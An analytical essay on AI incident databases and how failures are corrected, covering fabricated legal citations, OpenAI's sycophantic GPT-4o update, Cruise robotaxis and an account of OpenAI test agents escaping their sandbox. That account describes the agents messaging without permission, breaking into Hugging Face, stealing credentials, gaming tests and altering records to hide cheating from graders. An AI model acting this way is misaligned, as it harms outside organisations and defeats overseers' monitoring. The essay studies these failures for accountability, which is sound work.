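When organizations responded substantively to an incident, a court or regulator had often forced them to. Detroit's police tightened their rules on facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. They corrected the failure because someone outside the police had the power to act.

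### Failures that recur

Richards and her colleagues sorted many of the incidents into six typical kinds:

- social media companies showing users false or harmful content
- Tesla crashes (41 incidents)
- misbehaving language models that other businesses had built into their products
- government uses of AI, a third of them by police
- deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, audio or video, that people shared anonymously
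- scams, almost all of which used deepfakes (44 incidents)

Some of the Tesla crashes clearly repeated earlier ones. Several of the cars hit emergency vehicles, and a report on one crash into a parked police car noted that it was the third of its kind involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to give drivers using Autopilot stronger warnings. The following April, the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the recall was adequate, citing crashes in cars that already had the new software.

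The number 41 is not enough to answer that question. The AIID gives each crash a date, so a researcher could count how many came after the recall. To judge whether the recall worked, the researcher would also need to know how far people drove with Autopilot on before and after it, and which of the crashed cars had the update. Journalists are also more likely to report a crash involving a Tesla than one involving an ordinary car.

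Scams recur because the people causing the harm profit from it, whereas a carmaker loses money and reputation when its cars crash. In one AIID case, scammers posing as Brad Pitt reportedly took $850,000 from a French interior decorator over 18 months. Banks, platforms and the police can make such frauds harder, but a list of victims doesn't include the blocked attempts.

### Why the counts cannot show whether AI is getting safer

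The OECD's monitor counted about 2,700 incidents in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 6,900. These counts alone can't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous, because the monitor does not measure how quickly AI use is growing. The last two rows of the table use invented growth rates to show how much that growth matters.

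| | 2025 | 2026, at the pace so far |
|---|---|---|
| Change in incidents from the year before | +70% | +50% |
| Change in incidents per use, if use grows 30% a year | +31% | +15% |
| Change in incidents per use, if use doubles each year | −15% | −25% |

The same counts are thus compatible with AI becoming more harmful per use and with it becoming less so.

The databases also depend on what journalists choose to cover, and almost all of the AIID's reports are in English. Journalists favour surprising or controversial events, so a new kind of failure may get heavy coverage at first and very little once readers are used to it. The count would then fall even if the harm continued, so a decline would be no easier to interpret than a rise.

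Editors' choices also have a large effect on which incidents are recorded. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 entries that the AIID added from May to July 2026, which include a wrongful arrest from 2021 and an earthquake warning failure from 2023. After reading about manipulated videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched local coverage for earlier cases. Judging by their titles, 14 of the 25 new entries on political influence concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

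An entry can even be a sign that a problem is being corrected. Two entries in that batch are cases under the Take It Down Act, a 2025 US law against publishing intimate images without consent. More prosecutions would add entries even if the law were deterring other people.

### How bad was each incident?

One way to get more out of the records would be to track severity as well as numbers. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested how reliably people and language models can judge it. Two expert reviewers independently read the reports on 10 incidents and rated each incident for ten kinds of harm, which produced 100 pairs of ratings. MIT measured how well the pairs matched with a standard statistic:

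agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A gap of two grades counts four times as much as a gap of one. Perfect agreement scores 1, and ratings that match no better than chance score 0. The two reviewers scored 0.31, so their disagreement was 69% as large as it would have been if each had assigned the same grades at random. They agreed more on the AI Act's risk tiers, scoring 0.56.

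The low score may slightly exaggerate the reviewers' disagreement. Few incidents involve all ten kinds of harm, so the reviewers probably agreed that many of them were absent, and the formula heavily discounts agreement that was likely by chance. Ten incidents is also a very small sample. Still, if two experts reading the same reports differ this much, a modest change in average severity from one year to the next could easily be noise.

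Several language models matched the reviewers' final ratings after discussion at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other, although this is not a demanding standard for severity. On the AI Act's tiers, four of the eight models did worse than chance at first. MIT then rewrote the instructions, and one model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached the human level on all five classifications. MIT had developed the new instructions on the same 10 incidents used to test them, so it plans to check them on others. It will also reclassify the whole database with the improved method. This should keep people from mistaking the effects of a change of model for a real change in AI incidents, provided they don't compare the new ratings with charts made from the old ones.

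### Fabricated legal citations

False citations in court papers are a better test of whether people learn from an AI failure. Language models sometimes invent court cases, an error usually called hallucination. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check citations, judges can punish whoever files false ones, and courts publish their decisions.

The risk has also been public knowledge for years. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*. The lawyers had cited at least six cases that ChatGPT made up and, when challenged, submitted copies of the decisions that ChatGPT had also made up. The software developer Simon Willison wrote at the time that the story would probably spread widely enough to "inoculate" other lawyers. Two years later, he called that assumption naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025).

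By then Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, had started a database of such cases. *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Ochsner) reported 712 cases in December 2025. The database's page listed 1,455 in May 2026, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives 2,334 as of November 23.

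The rising total proves that the failure recurred, more than two thousand times, after courts had begun to punish it. Publicity and fines were not enough to stop it. But a running total can never fall, so it would have kept rising even if the problem had nearly disappeared. The number of new cases in each period is more informative, and in 2026 it has been going down:

| Quarter of 2026 | New cases |
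|---|---|
| First | 462 |
| Second | 435 |
| Third | 376 |
| Fourth, to late November | 117 |

Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. But the decline may be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin finds some decisions late. The database grew by 150 cases between October 10 and November 23 but had only 117 for the whole quarter to date, so some of the additions must have been older decisions. The counts for recent quarters will probably rise, while the first quarter's has had longer to fill in. Courts also rule some time after a lawyer files a brief, so each quarter's count partly reflects how people were using AI months earlier.

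The steep rise before 2026 needs similar caution. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 4 American entries involving lawyers for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to October 12. Charlotin began collecting cases only in April 2025, so some of that year's jump may come from closer searching. Some may also come from judges who had learned to recognise the problem.

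Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI, so nobody can calculate the error rate. Clio, which sells software to law firms, estimates in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* that there has been one documented hallucination for every 41,000 US cases filed since the start of 2023. Most of those cases probably involved no AI. If one in ten did, the rate among them would be about one in 4,100, not counting fake citations that nobody caught. AI use has certainly grown. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If the number of hallucination cases is falling while AI use rises, the error rate is falling even faster.

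The people who make the mistake also keep changing. Litigants without a lawyer account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill counted. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list of confirmed and suspected cases, which grew from 76 entries at the start of September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) to 100 eight weeks later (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Lee attributes 64% of the 100 to people representing themselves. Most of them rarely go to court and are unlikely to have heard of *Mata v. Avianca*, so a fine may teach one of them a lasting lesson without warning the next. An improvement to the AI tool reaches everyone who uses it, which makes Charlotin's explanation for the decline more believable than one based on deterrence.

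Warnings about false AI citations can fail even when they reach the right people. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised the court that it would not happen again, then cited nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence. The AIID has an entry on false citations that the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most crimes in England and Wales, reportedly filed in two extradition appeals in 2025. According to an extract in guestposter's *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), the *Guardian* reported in November 2026 that a senior CPS prosecutor had cited an imaginary case, apparently taken from an AI answer to an internet search. These examples don't show how often such warnings fail.

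The failure is also changing form. According to Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026), a US appeals court observed in February 2026 that the problem now often appears as false quotations or false statements of law. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but catching a false quotation from a real case requires reading the case. Research tools built for lawyers search real documents before they answer, which should reduce invented cases. However, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research published in 2025 that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. The products have changed since then, so those rates may be out of date. If fake cases disappear while false quotations multiply, part of any decline in Charlotin's count will be due to more errors going undetected.

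The evidence suggests that the problem of invented case names is correcting itself slowly, now mostly because the technology is improving. It doesn't yet show whether subtler legal errors will correct themselves or lock in.

### What the databases would need to record

The AIID's listed fields, MIT's five classifications and the fields in Charlotin's data don't cover whether anyone could undo the harm or how long the failure took to correct. Researchers can piece together some of this from the AIID. The publication dates of its news reports show how soon people reacted to an incident, and the title of one robotaxi entry mentions the recall that followed. Charlotin's data includes fines and professional sanctions against the person who made the mistake, but has no separate field for whether the client's case recovered.

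Four additional fields would make it possible to tell a self-correcting failure from a ratcheting one:

| Field | What it would help to show | Example for a fabricated citation |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of use | Whether the failure is becoming rarer per use | The number of filings prepared with the tool |
| Date of fix | How long correction took | When the tool's maker added a citation check |
| Recurrence | Whether the fix worked | Later fake citations from the same tool or law firm |
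| Remaining harm | What nobody has restored | A judgment that relied on a fake case and still stands |

In another AIID entry, an Indian company-law tribunal reportedly relied on invented precedents in a ruling. False citations in a judgment can keep misleading readers until someone marks them as false.

News reports will rarely supply these fields. The companies that run AI systems know how much people use them and when the systems changed, but few have a reason to publish this information. The databases' editors could record recurrence and remaining harm by returning to old entries, though this would leave less time for adding new ones. Governments could require companies to report AI incidents, as they do for air accidents, but *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had reasonably stable arrangements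 for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

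## Which AI failures have been corrected, and what corrected them?

Incident databases contain little information about repairs, but companies and regulators have described a few in detail. OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered users within days. California took a company's robotaxis off the road about three weeks after one dragged a pedestrian. In 2026, OpenAI staff saw AI agents breaking the rules of their tests. The company stopped the agents nearly eight weeks later, after they had broken into another company's systems.

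### OpenAI's flattering update

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery, and that the user ratings probably added to the flattery because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

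The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial was unlikely to catch the fault, because it measured user approval, much as the new training signal did. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the good results from the tests and the trial, and decided to launch the update.

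OpenAI finished rolling out the ChatGPT update on Friday, April 25. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was supporting delusions and destructive ideas, and AI experts and former executives also raised concerns. By Sunday OpenAI agreed that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

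This failure was unusually easy to correct. The flattery was so blatant that users could recognise it without technical knowledge. OpenAI both received the complaints and ran the model, and it had kept the old version, so it could switch back before it understood the cause. But 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and switching back could not undo the effects of bad advice that some of them had already followed.

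OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over problems with behaviour or personality, even when the metrics look good. It also said it would give expert testers more weight and announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. These changes address the decision that went wrong, because a tester's unease could now stop a release. But they are OpenAI's promises about its own conduct, and outsiders can't easily check how often this has happened.

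Sycophancy was still a problem in August 2025, after the rollback, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?*, a page accompanying a book against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The page also argues that developers retrain a model until a bad behaviour becomes rare, without learning what went wrong inside it. That criticism is partly fair to OpenAI, which traced the flattery to its training changes but offered this only as an early assessment. Milder flattery is also harder to correct, because users who enjoy it don't complain and will rate it well in trials.

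### Cruise, Waymo and the value of a permit

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

Companies need a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles to run driverless cars in the state. On October 24 the department suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Officials said Cruise had first shown them a video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise said it had shown them the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that Cruise's staff had played the full video, or tried to, but had not pointed out the dragging.

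Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country two days after the suspension. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after a similar collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The crash clearly damaged Cruise, but safety regulation alone does not explain why the programme ended.

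The permit mattered because a regulator can suspend it and keep the cars off the road while the company makes its case. When no permit is required, a regulator often has to prove a defect while the product stays in use. A permit also gives companies a reason to be candid, since they can lose their whole business if they mislead the regulator. It allows smaller steps too. Two months before the suspension, the department had asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine. A regulator still has to be willing to use such a power, as the FAA's delay over the 737 MAX showed.

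Mileage data serve a different purpose, which is to help judge whether a company's cars are unusually dangerous. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, studied 736 crashes that happened on public roads while the automation was engaged. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, about 22% were serious enough that a driver would probably have had to report them to the police. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, accounted for 89 of these and Cruise for 50.

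Waymo looks worse on those counts, which don't account for mileage. Of Waymo's 89 crashes, 64 happened in driverless operation, over about 50 million miles, or roughly 1.3 per million miles. IIHS could not calculate a rate for Cruise because it had no mileage for the company. Cruise's 50 crashes would come to 10 per million miles if its cars had driven 5 million miles, and to 2.5 if they had driven 20 million. California had good reason to suspend a company that it believed had misled it, but we can't tell from these data whether the suspension made the streets safer.

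Waymo publishes a comparison of its crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance. The last two columns below are calculated from the two before them, so they are approximate.

| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | 58 | 3 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | 1,026 | 185 |
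| Pedestrian injured | 93% | 87 | 94 | 7 |
| Cyclist injured | 86% | 56 | 65 | 9 |

The figure for serious injuries is the most striking but the least certain, because it is based on about three crashes. Three more would have lowered the reduction to 90%. The figure for all injuries is based on far more crashes.

The human figures in the comparison are partly estimates, because many crashes between human drivers never reach a police report, while Waymo records even minor contact, according to EVwire. Waymo adjusts its injury benchmark for this underreporting. The comparison covers surface streets but not freeways. A peer-reviewed study of an earlier 56 million miles reached similar results, with 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

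Waymo's fleet now drives about 4 million miles a week, so it covers that study's mileage every 14 weeks. If its cars became noticeably worse at avoiding common kinds of crash, the data should show it within months. Waymo's record suggests that driverless taxis can operate with few serious crashes, so regulators can remove a bad operator without giving up the technology. The record doesn't prove that Cruise fixed its cars, since the two companies used different software.

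### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. The agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, although nobody had told them to attack anyone. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release.

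The following timeline comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet, both without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert leads on-call staff to a hacking test; they advise that it need not stop |
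| July 5 | After an outage, security staff find that agents have compromised an internal service, take it offline and rebuild it |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents are again exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
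| July 20–21 | OpenAI links its agents to the breach, tells Hugging Face and then the public |

OpenAI's staff noticed the behaviour early, but the leaders handling the July 5 response did not know about the agents' messaging or understand its significance. They saw a damaged internal service and repaired it. They removed exposed credentials and blocked a known weakness, and the rebuild wiped the agents' messages as a side effect.

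The repair left the agents' habits unchanged, and OpenAI then gave them the same tests. During training, some models had earned rewards for cheating that nobody caught, and the cheating had become more common. Many of the test's tasks may also have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Stuck agents kept looking for another way to get a passing score, and within a day or so of the restart they had found a new way out.

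The June 27 decision is harder to explain as a failure of communication. According to OpenAI, the staff on call had traced the alert to the hacking test and seen that agents were using it to pass messages. They had most of the facts that mattered but still let the test run. They may have done so because strange behaviour is easy to excuse in a test that asks a model to hack things.

Hugging Face discovered the attack without OpenAI's help. On July 17 OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. By the time OpenAI realised its models were responsible, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder. The two companies then compared evidence, and the credentials OpenAI's agents had taken matched those Hugging Face knew an attacker had stolen.

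Later changes went much further than the July 5 repair. OpenAI shut down the experimental model and locked away its parameters. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the latest models it planned to release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. New tests have tighter limits on internet access, and automated monitors now read the written reasoning of OpenAI's more capable models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests.

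OpenAI also now requires staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On June 27, the test had continued because nobody thought it had to stop. The company is setting clearer rules about who must be told of a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The result is encouraging, but this was not a very hard test, because the company had already studied the incident and improved its monitoring to catch the same kinds of behaviour.

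OpenAI already had part of the remedy. It was using such monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. In later experiments, the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT reduced its tendency to attack outside systems, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. Similarly, OpenAI's researchers were studying emotional reliance when the company released the GPT-4o update, but it did not test for it before release. In both cases, part of the company had useful knowledge that did not affect the decision until after the harm.

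OpenAI let outsiders examine some of the evidence. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company. They needed OpenAI's invitation, whereas aviation investigators don't need one from an airline. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers only June 26 to July 13, so what the public knows about the missed signs in May and the response after July 19 comes mainly from OpenAI.

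The disclosure also prompted a rival, Anthropic, to check its own records for the same failure. It found three incidents in which its models had left a test and entered other organisations' systems, as *What Makes a Warning Shot?* recounts. Anthropic's ordinary monitoring had missed this harm. Meta also reported a case on August 6.

### What governments did next

American officials responded within two weeks of the disclosure. On August 3, the leaders of a House of Representatives subcommittee on cybersecurity called OpenAI's chief executive in for a briefing. The same day, fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve all data relevant to the incident.

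The incidents came just before August 2, when the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. On July 31, Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The Commission was also adding 38 people to its AI Office and had opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to Fortune (2026). This expansion coincided with the start of enforcement, so the incidents may have had little to do with it.

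The Commission took its first regulatory step under the Act on August 26, when it sent questions to more than 30 AI companies, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the breaches, including whether any organisations in the EU had been affected.

Formal EU investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A European Commission spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

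It isn't clear that the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during internal tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this doubt in October. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers this.

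California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash, while the Commission was still deciding whether to open a case more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure. California had an easier task, because Cruise's car had injured someone on a public road and could not operate there without the state's permission. OpenAI needed no permission to run its test, and the decision to stop was its own. A fine might make other companies more careful, but it would come long after the event.

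### Do warning shots bring correction in time?

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". In August 2026, researchers who want an immediate halt to the development of more capable AI proposed criteria for judging whether a warning shot will succeed. Their bar is high because they define success as effective action against the danger of superintelligence. The table applies their criteria to the incident, except the requirement that the event be likely enough to happen, since it did happen.

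| Criterion | What it requires | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Timely | People can still prevent the larger danger | Probably met: OpenAI could still shut the model down |
| Visceral | The event makes a strong impression | Weak: it caused no visible disruption to daily life |
| Sudden | The impact comes in a short period | Mostly met: the main attack and the disclosure both came in July |
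| Unexpected | It surprises the people whose minds need to change | Met for many officials, less so for specialists |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it | Clearly met: the developer said so |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Partly met: officials objected, but mostly to poor safeguards |
| Response available | A workable policy is ready and has advocates | Partly met: the EU had a new law, with a research exemption |

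Some of these criteria can conflict. OpenAI could identify its agents because it had detailed records of a test on its own computers, but few people outside the industry felt any effect. A pandemic created with AI's help would make a far stronger impression, but investigators might never establish AI's role, just as researchers still dispute the origin of COVID-19.

The incident surprised officials, although *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists several earlier signs. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude model to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. That winter, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had escaped a test environment. None of these led to much action in Washington.

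The essay suggests that the July incidents had more effect partly because the companies stressed their importance. Anthropic had described the April escape deep inside a 244-page document, and the details of the Mexican attack came from lesser-known security firms. If this is right, a warning's effect depends heavily on whether the company with the most to lose from it draws attention to it. The essay also acknowledges that OpenAI's incident was technically more serious than Anthropic's, which may be why officials singled OpenAI out. There are too few cases to separate the two explanations.

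A warning about AI can also become a reason to use more of it. OpenAI's technical report concludes that companies will need "deeper adoption of AI for defensive purposes". This may be good advice, because other developers' models will soon have similar abilities and attackers will use them. It also lets a company take the incident very seriously without concluding that anyone should stop building more capable models.

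A year earlier, If Anyone Builds It had described the world's response to previous warning signs as a "collective shrug". The Hugging Face incident drew a larger response, since a leading developer paused important training and officials in the United States and Europe demanded answers. The page's comparison with COVID-19 is harder to dismiss. The pandemic killed millions of people and, whether or not the virus escaped from a laboratory, was an obvious occasion to restrict research that makes viruses more dangerous. Restricting it would have been a fairly easy precaution, yet in August 2025 such research was continuing largely unrestricted around the world.

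Others think correction won't require a catastrophe. They point out that concern about AI has grown for more than 15 years, and especially fast since the start of 2026. Job losses could create political pressure without any loss of control over AI. Small incidents and public appeals, including calls from AI company employees to slow development, can reach people who haven't been paying attention. Politicians have a personal reason to act early, because a disaster involving superintelligence could kill them too. On this view, AI resembles nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognised before anyone had detonated one.

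One objection is that most people change their minds after vivid experiences, not after arguments. The nuclear comparison also shows that recognizing a danger can achieve little on its own. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, but they never agreed on the details. Recognizing a danger gives people a reason to act, but they also need the power to act and a remedy that works.

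The argument that small incidents help prevent larger ones is strongest when both involve the same kind of danger. Agents escaping from tests embarrassed OpenAI, cost it money and exposed faults that its own staff could fix, so it made large changes within weeks. Addressing the larger danger of superintelligence requires action from governments and rival companies that the escapes did not harm, and about four months of letters and information requests are weak evidence that they will act in time.

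Later warnings may also be harder to detect. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to hide cheating from a test's grader by erasing or altering records of their actions. The models described these attempts in their written reasoning, so a monitor that read the reasoning could catch them. This monitoring would fail if future models stopped writing down their plans.

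## When does competition remove a harm, and when does it reward it?

In most of the cases so far, the correction came from the company responsible, a court or a regulator. Customers can also force one by taking their money to a rival. This works reliably only under four conditions:

- The buyer suffers the harm.
- The buyer can see it.
- The buyer can trace it to the product.
- The buyer can switch to something better.

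A small firm whose transcription software keeps misspelling its clients' names meets all four conditions. The mistakes embarrass the firm, anyone can spot them, they plainly come from the software, and a rival product costs about the same. The software's maker will probably fix the problem or lose the customer.

Subpostmasters suffered from Horizon's errors, saw the false shortfalls and often blamed the software, but they could not switch because the Post Office had chosen the system for them. The harm from leaded petrol was hard to trace, since no parent could have linked a child's trouble at school to the fuel in passing cars. AI can also make harm harder to trace, because many businesses build chatbots on another company's model. A customer who gets bad advice from a travel agent's chatbot will blame the travel agent, and may then go to another agent that uses the same model.

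Often only some buyers meet each condition, so the share who meet all of them can be small. Suppose a fault harms 1,000 customers. If half of them notice it, half of those trace it to the product, and a fifth of those can easily switch, the seller loses only 50 customers. Fixing the fault pays only if it costs less than those 50 customers are worth to the seller.

### Why do models still guess?

Made-up answers harm the people who pay for them, so competition ought to reduce them. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures the problem with 3,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health and business. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what it calls the hallucination rate as

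guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it didn't know. Leading models differed enormously in autumn 2026:

| Model | Developer | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
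| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

Artificial Analysis reported OpenAI's figure in a November post, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, and Anthropic's in an October post, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. It ran the OpenAI and Anthropic models at maximum effort, which allows the most computation, and Google's two models at high effort.

The guessing rate does not measure how much a model knows. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other 10 has a rate of 100%, yet it makes only 10 mistakes. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54. Combining these scores with the guessing rates gives roughly 65 right and 17 wrong answers per 100 questions for Claude, and 59 right and 5 wrong for Gemini. A pharmacist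 should prefer Gemini. Someone who checks every answer might reasonably prefer Claude, so part of the gap may reflect what different customers want.

But most customers can't see the gap. A wrong answer can look as confident as a right one, and people often ask a model because they can't easily check the answer themselves. Customers therefore have to rely on published tests, many of which have encouraged guessing. As Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out, a test that rewards right answers without penalising wrong ones gives developers a reason to build models that attempt every question.

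The firm's overall ranking penalises guessing only lightly. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on these questions makes up 10% of the score and avoiding guesses another 5%. Cutting the guessing rate from 59% to 4% would therefore add less than 3 points out of 100, which a developer could also gain by improving at coding or science. The November post that reported the 59% rate for OpenAI's model also ranked that model second overall.

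Even so, some developers have improved quickly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. Google made a larger change, going from guessing more than Anthropic to guessing far less. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports a rate of 88% for Google's earlier Gemini 3 Pro, with 54% of answers correct, and 58% for Claude Opus 4.5, with 43% correct.

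These comparisons over time are rough, because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. The change may explain why OpenAI's rate appears to have risen from 51% to 59%. The figures do show that a developer can reduce guessing a great deal within about a year, so the remaining gap probably has more to do with priorities than with technical limits. They don't show that competition caused the improvements.

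### When customers like the fault

People dislike made-up answers once they discover them, but many enjoy flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models flatter users and how flattery affects people.

The researchers gave 11 models more than 11,000 prompts and found that the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. About 2,000 of the prompts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all of these cases, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. One poster had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. Reddit's top answer explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable", according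 to The Decoder.

Three experiments then tested the effects on 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read an answer that either supported or criticised them. The first experiment also varied whether the answer sounded warm or neutral, and the second varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers told one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper).

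The table gives the estimated difference that flattery made, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined dispute, varying tone (804 people) | Imagined dispute, varying source (801 people) | Real dispute (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
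| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the real disputes, flattery made people about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Flattery also affected behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

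Labeling answers as AI-written didn't reduce their influence, although participants who believed an answer came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed a person had written it. Many also described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair", and the 2025 version of the paper found such descriptions about equally common for both models. These users enjoyed the flattery but also failed to recognize it.

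The experiments had no neutral model for comparison, an important gap that Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. The flattering model's rival had instructions to disapprove of the user, so some of the difference may come from people's dislike of being scolded. Given that, a preference of about half a point is fairly small. A tactful model that sometimes disagreed might compete well against a flatterer, but the experiments didn't test one. They also measured what people said they would do after a single session, not whether they came back.

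The paper concludes that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because flattery attracts users and developers train models on users' ratings. Complaints still limit how much flattery a company can keep, as they did with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. A company that follows its ratings would therefore tend to keep as much flattery as users will accept without noticing.

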